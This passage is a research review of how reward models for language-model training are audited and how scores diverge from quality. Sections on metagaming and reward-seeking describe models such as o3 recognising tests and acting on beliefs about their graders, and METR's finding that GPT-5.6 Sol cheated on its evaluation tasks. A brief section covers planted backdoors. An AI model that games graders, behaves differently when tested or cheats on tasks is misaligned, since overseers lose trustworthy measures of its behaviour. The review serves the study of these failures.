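Pooling across questions can also hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that adjusts scores for length after training. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it lowered the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n compares answers to the same question, and among those the four newer models ended up with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than before the correction.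 This failure doesn't involve any intervention by a policy, and an audit could have found it by grouping unedited answers by question.

### Significance tests across many edits

Anyone who tests many edits on many reward models will find some apparent weaknesses by chance. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the audit as a series of statistical tests. They tested 26 reward models by applying ten kinds of edit to comparisons from RM-Bench, a public benchmark. Five kinds changed the user's prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link. The other five changed the answers by replacing words with synonyms, extending the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or both translating and restructuring it.

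For each comparison, the test uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer before and after the edit. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. A reward model can therefore fail the test while still ranking every pair correctly.

Zang and colleagues test whether a fall could be due to chance by randomly flipping the signs of the individual differences many times. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped data show what chance alone would produce. If c of B rounds of flipping give a test statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The test does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and in many cases they were not.

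Testing 26 reward models on ten edits each takes 260 tests, so a 5 per cent threshold would produce about 13 false alarms even if no model had a weakness. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Their version sets a separate threshold for each test, because real weaknesses may be more common among edits to answers than among edits to prompts.

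On the chat comparisons, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. Substituting synonyms did so for 20, and extending the text did so for only four. Weaknesses were much less common on mathematics and code.

The length result does not rule out a bias towards long answers. The edit adds detail and structure as well as length. If it lengthens both answers in a comparison, a constant bonus for length cancels out. The test also treats only falls in confidence as weaknesses, so it does not count the rise in confidence that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B showed after the extension (effect size −0.382).

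Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts what happens in training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used PPO to train two policies with each. One policy was trained under normal conditions and the other on edited prompts, with instructions to answer in the edited styles. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The policy trained under the edited conditions won less often when the reward model's measured risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881).

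This is useful evidence that the measured weaknesses matter, but the correlation overstates how finely the audit can rank reward models. The experiment used five models from each end of the scale, so an audit that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the models within each group at random would still have an average correlation of −0.76. The training conditions also contained the same kinds of edit as the audit, so the experiment supports a prediction about how well training works when those edits are present, but it did not test whether a policy would find a weakness by itself.

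### Features that nobody edits

Someone has to choose the features in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Editing any of these does not show how the reward model scores fabricated quotations.

An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows that correcting a reward for one feature can make another worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The largest penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens without a penalty to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent.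 Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

They interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That may be right, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models were on average 22.6 per cent less accurate when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. But the policy may have dropped its caveats because they were the easiest words to cut, and Lamparth and colleagues themselves note that a length penalty discourages hedging. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that does not penalise uncertainty would help separate the two explanations. Either way, an audit that edited only length would have missed the problem, whereas one that also edited expressions of uncertainty would have exposed the reward model's bias against them.

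Length can also correlate with less obvious features of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A reward model that favours short answers might therefore also favour flattery.

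They also prove a more general limit. In a model with normally distributed features, they construct four reference policies for which all audit-set measurements are identical, including the true reward. Removing a bias from the reward model succeeds cleanly with the first policy. With the second, the true reward rises but another bias also shifts. The correction fails with the third because another bias takes over, and with the fourth because it goes too far. The audit set cannot distinguish these outcomes because it does not depend on the reference policy. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting another.

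An edit can also change quality by accident. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate verbosity with a pair of answers about exercise. The short one says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one is wordy, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so a reward model that prefers it may be rewarding the extra information. Labelling both versions again, as they did, reduces this problem if the annotators judge the content carefully. Fein and colleagues avoid part of it by using maths problems, whose answers they can check, but responses to most open-ended requests can't be checked this way.

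### Can developers calculate the direction of gaming?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that developers can predict before deployment which features a policy will exaggerate. They adapt an economic model of an employee who divides limited effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer measures. For each dimension of quality, let w be its true weight and r its weight in the reward model. The distortion index is

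D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' real aims. Dimensions that the reward model does not measure have r = 0. According to Wang and Huang, a policy invests too much in a measured dimension if D is above one and too little if D is below one.

One advantage of the index over a correlation is that r measures how the score responds to an intervention on a dimension. Developers can also rank the dimensions without knowing λ, because the order depends only on r/w. They could have used the index to predict the effect of a length penalty on confidence, if they had listed confidence as a dimension and given it a suitable weight.

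But the threshold of one is wrong in general, because dimensions compete for the same effort. Suppose three dimensions have true weights of 1, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The reward model gives the first a weight of 5, the second 1.4 and the third none, so the indices are 3, 1.2 and 0.5. By the threshold, the second should receive too much effort, but it gets 13 per cent of the total instead of the ideal third, because the first takes 84 per cent. It is certain only that the dimension with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little. The threshold also depends on the units of the reward score, which are arbitrary.

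Obtaining r is harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose automatic differentiation, which calculates how a model's output responds to small changes in its inputs. But a reward model's inputs are tokens, and no token corresponds to factual accuracy or verbosity. For models whose internals are inaccessible, they propose perturbing the answers and observing the score. With text, this means making controlled edits, which carry the same risk of changing several features at once.

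The true weights are the most serious difficulty. Wang and Huang would estimate them by asking experts or users, and assume every weight is positive. If length has no value in itself, its weight is zero and the index is undefined. If developers dislike length, its weight is negative and the formula can predict a distortion in the wrong direction. With w = −0.5, r = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the index is 0, which predicts answers that are too short.

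When the true weight of length is small but positive, the index depends heavily on its exact value. With r and λ both at 0.5, the index is 3 if the weight is 0.1 and 25.5 if it is 0.01, and few experts could tell those weights apart. If longer explanations improve answers, as in the second causal structure, the weight is 0.5 and the index is 1, which predicts no distortion. Held-out data cannot show which weight is right, because the data are the same under both structures.

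Wang and Huang report no experiments. They point out that the index agrees with known cases of flattery and excessive length, but they chose the relative weights in those examples already knowing the outcome. A proper test would require fixing the list of dimensions and the weights before training a policy, and then checking which features changed.

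## Policies and developers that respond to the scorer

A policy can learn to pad its answers without knowing anything about the reward model, and even Wang and Huang's distortion index does not require such knowledge. Other failures begin when a policy or a person knows or guesses how the scorer works and acts on it.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

In its loosest sense, "adversarial" describes any optimiser that finds an error in the scorer by trying many outputs. Best-of-10,000 sampling does this when it draws an answer containing a string of characters that raises the score. The procedure has no goal of its own and no model of how the scorer works, so Manheim and Garrabrant would class this failure as regressional or extremal, not adversarial.

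A policy can also represent its scorer and act on what it believes the scorer rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped, and does so out of habit, is hacking the reward without considering the grader. A reward-seeker would change its behaviour if it came to believe that the grader penalises skipped tests.

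A reward-seeking policy must have beliefs about the scorer, but it need not have a goal beyond a high score. It may value the score for its own sake or use high scores to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, valuing the score itself is closer to a cobra effect, because training created that goal, while protecting another aim is adversarial misalignment.

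People also use the word when a developer tunes a model to a known test. The developer is then the agent with its own goal, which is to get a good result. The model may have no goals and no information about the test.

| What responds to the scorer | Does it need to know how the scorer works? | Does it need its own goal? | Why a fixed audit may miss the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that tries many outputs | No | No | The error is too rare to appear in the sample |
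| A policy that models its scorer | It needs beliefs, which may be wrong | It must want a high score, at least as a means | The policy may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested |
| A developer who tunes a model to a test | Yes | Yes | The model improves on the test but not on what the test leaves out |

An optimiser without goals can still produce an adversary. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain elements that implement adversarial strategies, and a search over policies might select one. All three situations can produce high scores with poor quality, so this symptom alone does not identify the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats the four Goodhart categories as candidate explanations that each need evidence of a mechanism.

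### Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law

Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a regulator and an agent who each have a goal and a metric:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X.

The regulator's metric, M_R, is its goal plus an error X. The agent knows how the regulator will choose, and its own metric, M_A, is its goal multiplied by X. The agent first discards the states with low M_A, and the regulator then selects the states with high M_R from the rest.

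Manheim and Garrabrant state that if X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the agent's goal and metric are uncorrelated over all states. This needs a condition that they leave out. If G_A is independent of X, then

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A²] × E[X] − E[G_A]² × E[X] = μ × Var(G_A),

which is zero only if μ is zero. The condition costs the agent little, because it can subtract the mean from X before multiplying.

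The regulator's selection changes the average of X. If G_A is also independent of G_R, the covariance among the selected states is E[X | selected] × Var(G_A). States with high G_R + X tend to have high X, so this covariance is positive even when μ is zero.

Suppose a company uses a reward model to decide which answers to publish, and a seller supplies the answers. Each answer is right (G_R = 1) or wrong (−1), is a bulleted list (X = 1) or plain prose (−1), and recommends the seller's product (G_A = 1) or a rival's (−1). The seller has 800 answers, 100 of each of the eight kinds. The company publishes only answers with the top score of 2, which are the right answers in list form.

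If the seller submits every answer, the company publishes 200 answers, half of which recommend the seller's product. The seller could instead submit only the 400 answers with M_A = 1, which are lists that recommend its own product and prose that recommends the rival's.

| | All 800 answers | The seller's 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 50% |
| In list form | 50% | 50% |
| Recommend the seller's product | 50% | 50% |
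| Right answer outscores wrong answer | 75% of pairs, the rest tied | 75% of pairs, the rest tied |
| Published answers that recommend the seller's product | 50% | 100% |

In an audit of all 800 answers, the correlation between the agent's goal G_A and its metric M_A is zero. Among the 200 top-scoring answers, X is always 1, so M_A equals G_A and the correlation is perfect. The seller's submissions also look balanced on every line of the table until the company selects from them. An auditor could find the problem only by checking which product the top-scoring submissions recommend, and only after the seller had acted.

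The same thing happens in the earlier example with normal noise. Suppose the seller submits an answer only if G_A and the reward model's error have the same sign. This leaves the joint distribution of true reward and score unchanged, so ranking accuracy is still 80.4 per cent, and the best-of-1000 winner still has an average true reward of 2.65. But the share of winners that recommend the seller's product rises from 50 to almost 99 per cent.

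The company has lost nothing in either example, judged by its own stated goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent's selection makes the metric less useful to the regulator, but selection alone doesn't have this effect. It could if the seller submitted only answers with large errors, which adds noise to the score, or if the two goals conflicted. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, assumes a conflict because both goals depend on the same resources.

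### Models that recognise a test

A policy usually cannot choose which of its answers an auditor sees, but it can behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model became more likely to recognise tests during part of its training. They scored the model with evaluations of whether it deceives people or breaks rules when it has a reason to, and the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned being in such an evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

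Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that this rise happened during training focused on capabilities, before any safety training and without any environments like those in the evaluations. The same measure stayed at zero on capability evaluations. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general, which they call metagaming, increased on both kinds of evaluation. Metagaming also rose in environments where the length of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

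Suppose a policy breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the cases it does not recognise as tests, and never breaks it in cases it does recognise. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of test cases, the measured rate is 7.9 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate is 1 per cent, and adding more test cases of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The effect on real scores is less consistent. The earlier study found that o3's remarks about being tested influenced how often it misbehaved. But in many of the environments that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, misbehaviour stayed high or increased while metagaming was common. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what its designers want. For example, it might conclude that the graders reward following every instruction when they are checking whether it refuses dangerous ones.

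Reading the model's reasoning may not show why it behaves well. In a test of whether the model falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the late capabilities checkpoint and the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. An audit that counts falsified records would give the same result in both cases.

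### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test more directly whether beliefs about a grader affect behaviour. They train two copies of a model on invented articles, textbooks and other documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain feature of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers use training instead of a prompt because models may distrust claims in a prompt.

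The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature. If the first copy uses it in 70 per cent of programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the documents only made the feature more salient or led the model to think users wanted it too.

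In checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training, the grader gap grew during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty in two evaluations also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. The scorer in the documents was a fictional grader for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program typically checks the answer.

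To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding feature, the gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change. This difference matched Redwood's impression of how strongly each model had learned to hack.

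The experiment is good evidence that some policies act on beliefs about their scorer, because it changes those beliefs and observes the result. How much policies do this in ordinary use is less clear, partly because the documents state the grader's preferences far more explicitly than most real environments would. None of these experiments tested how a policy responds to a learned reward model. A policy trained on one could plausibly form similar beliefs, but a preference score is harder to predict than whether a program passes its tests.

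### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The scorer was a suite of software tasks, not a reward model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the tasks forbade.

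| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the standard method depends on detecting cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

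These figures do not show which meaning of "adversarial" applies. METR observed that the model reasoned a lot about the evaluation environment, which suggests its cheating was more than habit. But METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation was not designed to distinguish a general tendency to seek reward from particular learned tricks.

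### Flaws that someone has planted

Whoever trains a scorer may be an adversary. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant flaws in a classifier that no feasible amount of testing would find. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a defender can reconstruct a flaw installed only through training labels, including preference labels, given the model's weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger.

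### Keeping the scorer secret

Most policies and developers have much less control than a malicious trainer, and a test may work better against them if they do not know its contents. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping proxies secret, as an employer does by not telling employees how it measures their work. Garrabrant expects this to help only against adversaries that are not superintelligent.

Secrecy can help, but it can fail quickly, as the seller's example shows. Suppose the seller knows that the reward model favours either lists or prose, but not which. If it guesses correctly, every published answer recommends its product; otherwise, every one recommends the rival's. With even odds, the seller gains nothing on average. But after seeing which of its answers the company publishes, it knows the favoured format and can exploit it in the next round.

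During reinforcement learning, every score changes the policy's parameters, so developers cannot keep the reward model's preferences from influencing the policy. Secrecy is more useful for a separate test whose results are not used in training. It helps only as long as the model cannot access the test, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating exposed information that METR had meant to hide. A model may also recognise the style of a test without having seen any of its questions.

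### Randomised private benchmarks

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer who wants a high score from an evaluator. Society cares about many tasks, each with its own weight, but the evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the developer has no reason to improve at tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed test can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks.

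One proposal is for the evaluator to draw a task at random from a private set after the developer has chosen its model. Under this scheme, the developer trains for the tasks it expects might appear, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The benefit comes from the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows.

For example, suppose society cares equally about tasks A and B, performance on each is the square root of the share of effort spent on it, and the evaluator knows only about A. If the test is published, the developer puts all its effort into A, and average performance is 0.5. If the test is secret and the developer thinks A and B are equally likely to appear, it splits its effort evenly, and the average is 0.71. If it thinks B has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing, it spends about 1 per cent of its effort on B, and the average is 0.55.

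The theorem for the general case bounds the loss to society by 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference in performance on any one task and TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and society's weights. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative when this distance is greater than a quarter, as in the example with a 10 per cent chance, where it is 0.4. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always possible to measure what developers believe.

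Repeated testing gradually reveals the private set. A score based on a single task is very noisy. Using k tasks reduces the variance roughly by a factor of k but gives the developer more information. After t rounds, the bound on the loss is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter to society. With N = 400 and k = 8, the fraction kt/(kt + N) is 17 per cent after ten rounds and 50 per cent after fifty.

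That rate assumes that the developer's initial beliefs carry as much weight as N observed tasks. The prior in the theorem gives them the weight of only one observation, which would make the fraction 89 per cent after a single round of eight. The protection could therefore wear off much faster than the formula implies.

The evaluator can counter the leak by continuing to look for gaps, for example through reports of failures in use, and adding the missing tasks. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the loss to society kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its test. When the evaluator made corrections, the loss rose at first and then declined. Both the evaluation and the developers were simulated, so real developers may learn faster or slower. Private tests make it harder for outsiders to check an evaluator's work.

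In the model, developers raise their scores by improving at the tasks, not by exploiting errors in the scoring. Drawing questions at random would not have stopped the seller, because the reward model in that example favours lists on every question. The company would also have to vary the scorer, for instance by choosing randomly among reward models with different errors.

### Metrics that resist manipulation

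Another option is to design a scorer that is hard to manipulate even when everyone knows how it works. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a metric statistically aligned if it correlates with human ratings. They call it strategically aligned if its scores fall when someone removes relevant information from a text and do not rise when someone changes the text without adding any.

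One study tested metrics that compare an answer, summary or review with a reference text. Some edits removed information, such as by deleting every other sentence, and others were meant to raise the score, such as by adding empty filler or making every claim more extreme. Language models used as judges correlated best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. These judges were evaluation metrics, not trained reward models, but ranking accuracy, like correlation with human ratings, measures statistical alignment.

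Metrics based on mutual information did better against manipulation. Mutual information measures how much one text reveals about another, and editing an answer without access to the reference text cannot increase it. In practice, a metric only estimates mutual information. Suppose its average error is at most ε both for the original answers and for every kind of manipulated answer. Then

average score after editing ≤ information after editing + ε ≤ information before editing + ε ≤ average score before editing + 2ε,

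so no manipulation can raise the average score by more than 2ε.

ε is hard to establish. An auditor can estimate the error on ordinary answers, but the guarantee needs the error to be small on every possible manipulation, and Xu and colleagues say it may be large on unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also fails if a model obtains the reference text, since copying from it adds shared information. Mutual information does not by itself distinguish a true verdict from a consistently reversed one, because each can be inferred exactly from the other.

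The experiments test six manipulations, and a metric passes if its average score does not rise significantly. A metric can pass more easily on a small set of texts, because a real increase may not reach statistical significance. As with controlled edits to reward models, a pass applies only to the manipulations the testers chose.

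## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the policies they select

Developers often pick a reward model from a public leaderboard, which ranks reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. A leaderboard is a shared static audit, and it helps only if higher-ranked reward models lead to better policies. To test this, researchers optimise a policy against each of several reward models, judge the quality of the resulting policies, and correlate it with the reward models' benchmark scores. The published correlations range from 0.87 to below zero.

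### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared at ICLR as Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Its benchmark has nearly 1,900 questions in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most questions, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The final score is the unweighted average over the six areas.

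For the best-of-n test, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest each time. The quality of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

This is a strong result, but the two measurements are similar. Picking the right answer out of four is nearly the same task as picking the best out of 16, and best-of-16 is mild optimisation, at 1.8 nats. The 113 reward models also ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation more likely. If scores and results are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.87, the correlation is only 0.59 within the top tenth of the leaderboard, where developers usually choose a model.

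Benchmark scores tracked policy performance less closely under PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained directly on the same preference data reached 60.3. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged close to 60.3.

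For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of training settings. Their results therefore show how good a policy can get with each reward model, but don't show any decline if training continues past that peak.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies than the rest. Malik and colleagues had built these reward models on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even a mismatch within one model family can hurt the policy. Policies also did worse when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the one used for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

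*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports similar results with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench roughly followed quality, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest one.

### Human votes on nine policies

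Most studies judge the optimised policies with another model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human voters, which is expensive and limited them to nine reward models. They trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without scoring new ones during training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then built a training set by marking its top-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and one from a randomly chosen rank as rejected.

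Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified models. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 earlier votes from the same site. The reward models' accuracy on those earlier votes best predicted the new ones, and Frick and colleagues report an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little and modest noise could reverse the order. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which is a possible sign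 of such tuning.

The *Preference Proxy Evaluations* web page lists each reward model's accuracy on difficult prompts and the score that voters gave its policy. The starting model scored 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on difficult prompts | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
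| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.71. Without the two Athene models, which are versions of one reward model, it drops to 0.28. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting model, but by less than the uncertainty of about ten points each way. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means voters would prefer the best to the worst 56 per cent of the time.

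Because both the benchmark labels and the final evaluation came from Chatbot Arena, any bias its voters share would raise the correlation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-preference metrics fell slightly. The correlations with a second set of metrics, which measure whether answers are correct, did not change.

They also warn that their results may not carry over to PPO. Under DPO, every training answer comes from the starting model, so a policy has less chance to find and reinforce new answers that exploit the reward model.

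### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen and colleagues produced reward models of varying quality by training ten copies of one model on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each copy served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the success of the optimised policy was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO without a KL penalty.

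They also checked how often the most accurate proxy produced the best policy. The proxy scored 1 if its policy ranked first of the nine, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO, against 0.31 for a random choice. Choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing but often misses the best reward model.

Wen and colleagues discuss these results in terms of the regressional Goodhart effect. This effect can explain why less accurate reward models lead to worse policies, but not why equally accurate ones lead to different policies, because accuracy determines the shortfall when the noise is independent and normal. In their best-of-n experiments, the gold reward hardly declined under one gold model, but under another it clearly declined for almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. They suggest that other Goodhart effects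 caused such outliers.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper contrast between two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B had accuracies of 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 per cent, and RRM-32B had 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1. Lai and colleagues used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

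They looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a cold explanation of anxiety. A judge that prefers the first answer because of its bullet points reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a policy trained with that judge could learn to write lists.

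To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On the first benchmark, the reasons failed this check for 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59 per cent of RRM-32B's. Their F-Score is the share of all comparisons in which the judge gave both a correct verdict and matching reasons. Over three benchmarks, the F-Score had Pearson correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

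This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues list benchmark scores and policy results for six other judges. Adding RRM-32B, with an average policy result of about 54.8, reproduces five of the six published correlations, so the analysis probably covers seven judges. For the six other judges alone, accuracy correlates with policy quality at 0.65 to 0.81, and the F-Score at 0.81 to 0.92. The F-Score is still the better predictor, but accuracy looks poor mainly because RRM-32B's accuracy score did not show that it was a bad judge.

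That one failure still matters, because avoiding a collapse is a major reason to audit a reward model. Checking the reasons adds information that a preference label lacks. However, a judge's written reasons may not be what caused its verdict, and the check depends on one model's opinion of what good reasons are. In one comparison, training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score on the first benchmark from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy's average result rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4.

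### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a different repair, because some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless under policy gradient and others speed up training. If answers share no features, training pushes each answer up at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 20 per cent of the time, and bad ones otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. Training pushes the policy towards each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer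 −1, the pushes become 0.020 and −0.004, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer. This error would lower the reward model's ranking accuracy even though it helps training.

Shang and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a small model to satisfy two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half the reward for each instruction satisfied could lead it to learn only the easy one. The model could learn both when they rewarded only answers that satisfied both.

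Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores all the rejected answers below the policy's current average reward, since training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. For example, if the average is 0, the preferred answer scores −1 and the rejected one scores −0.5, only ordinary accuracy counts an error. An auditor can calculate harm-aware accuracy before training but needs samples from the policy, so the result applies only to that policy.

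Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But all the Spearman correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy was measured on the same prompts used for training, so a change of prompts cannot explain the weak correlations. The trends were similar when a GPT model, rather than ArmoRM, judged the policies.

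### Does reinforcement learning leave the audited distribution?

Best-of-n gives better results, possibly because its answers stay close to those in the benchmark, while reinforcement learning produces answers unlike any the auditor has seen. If so, benchmarks miss extremal and causal effects that appear only under reinforcement learning.

Some of Wen and colleagues' findings support this. The most informative test pairs contain a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. One would expect this if PPO moves the policy further, into a range where accuracy on ordinary answers matters less.

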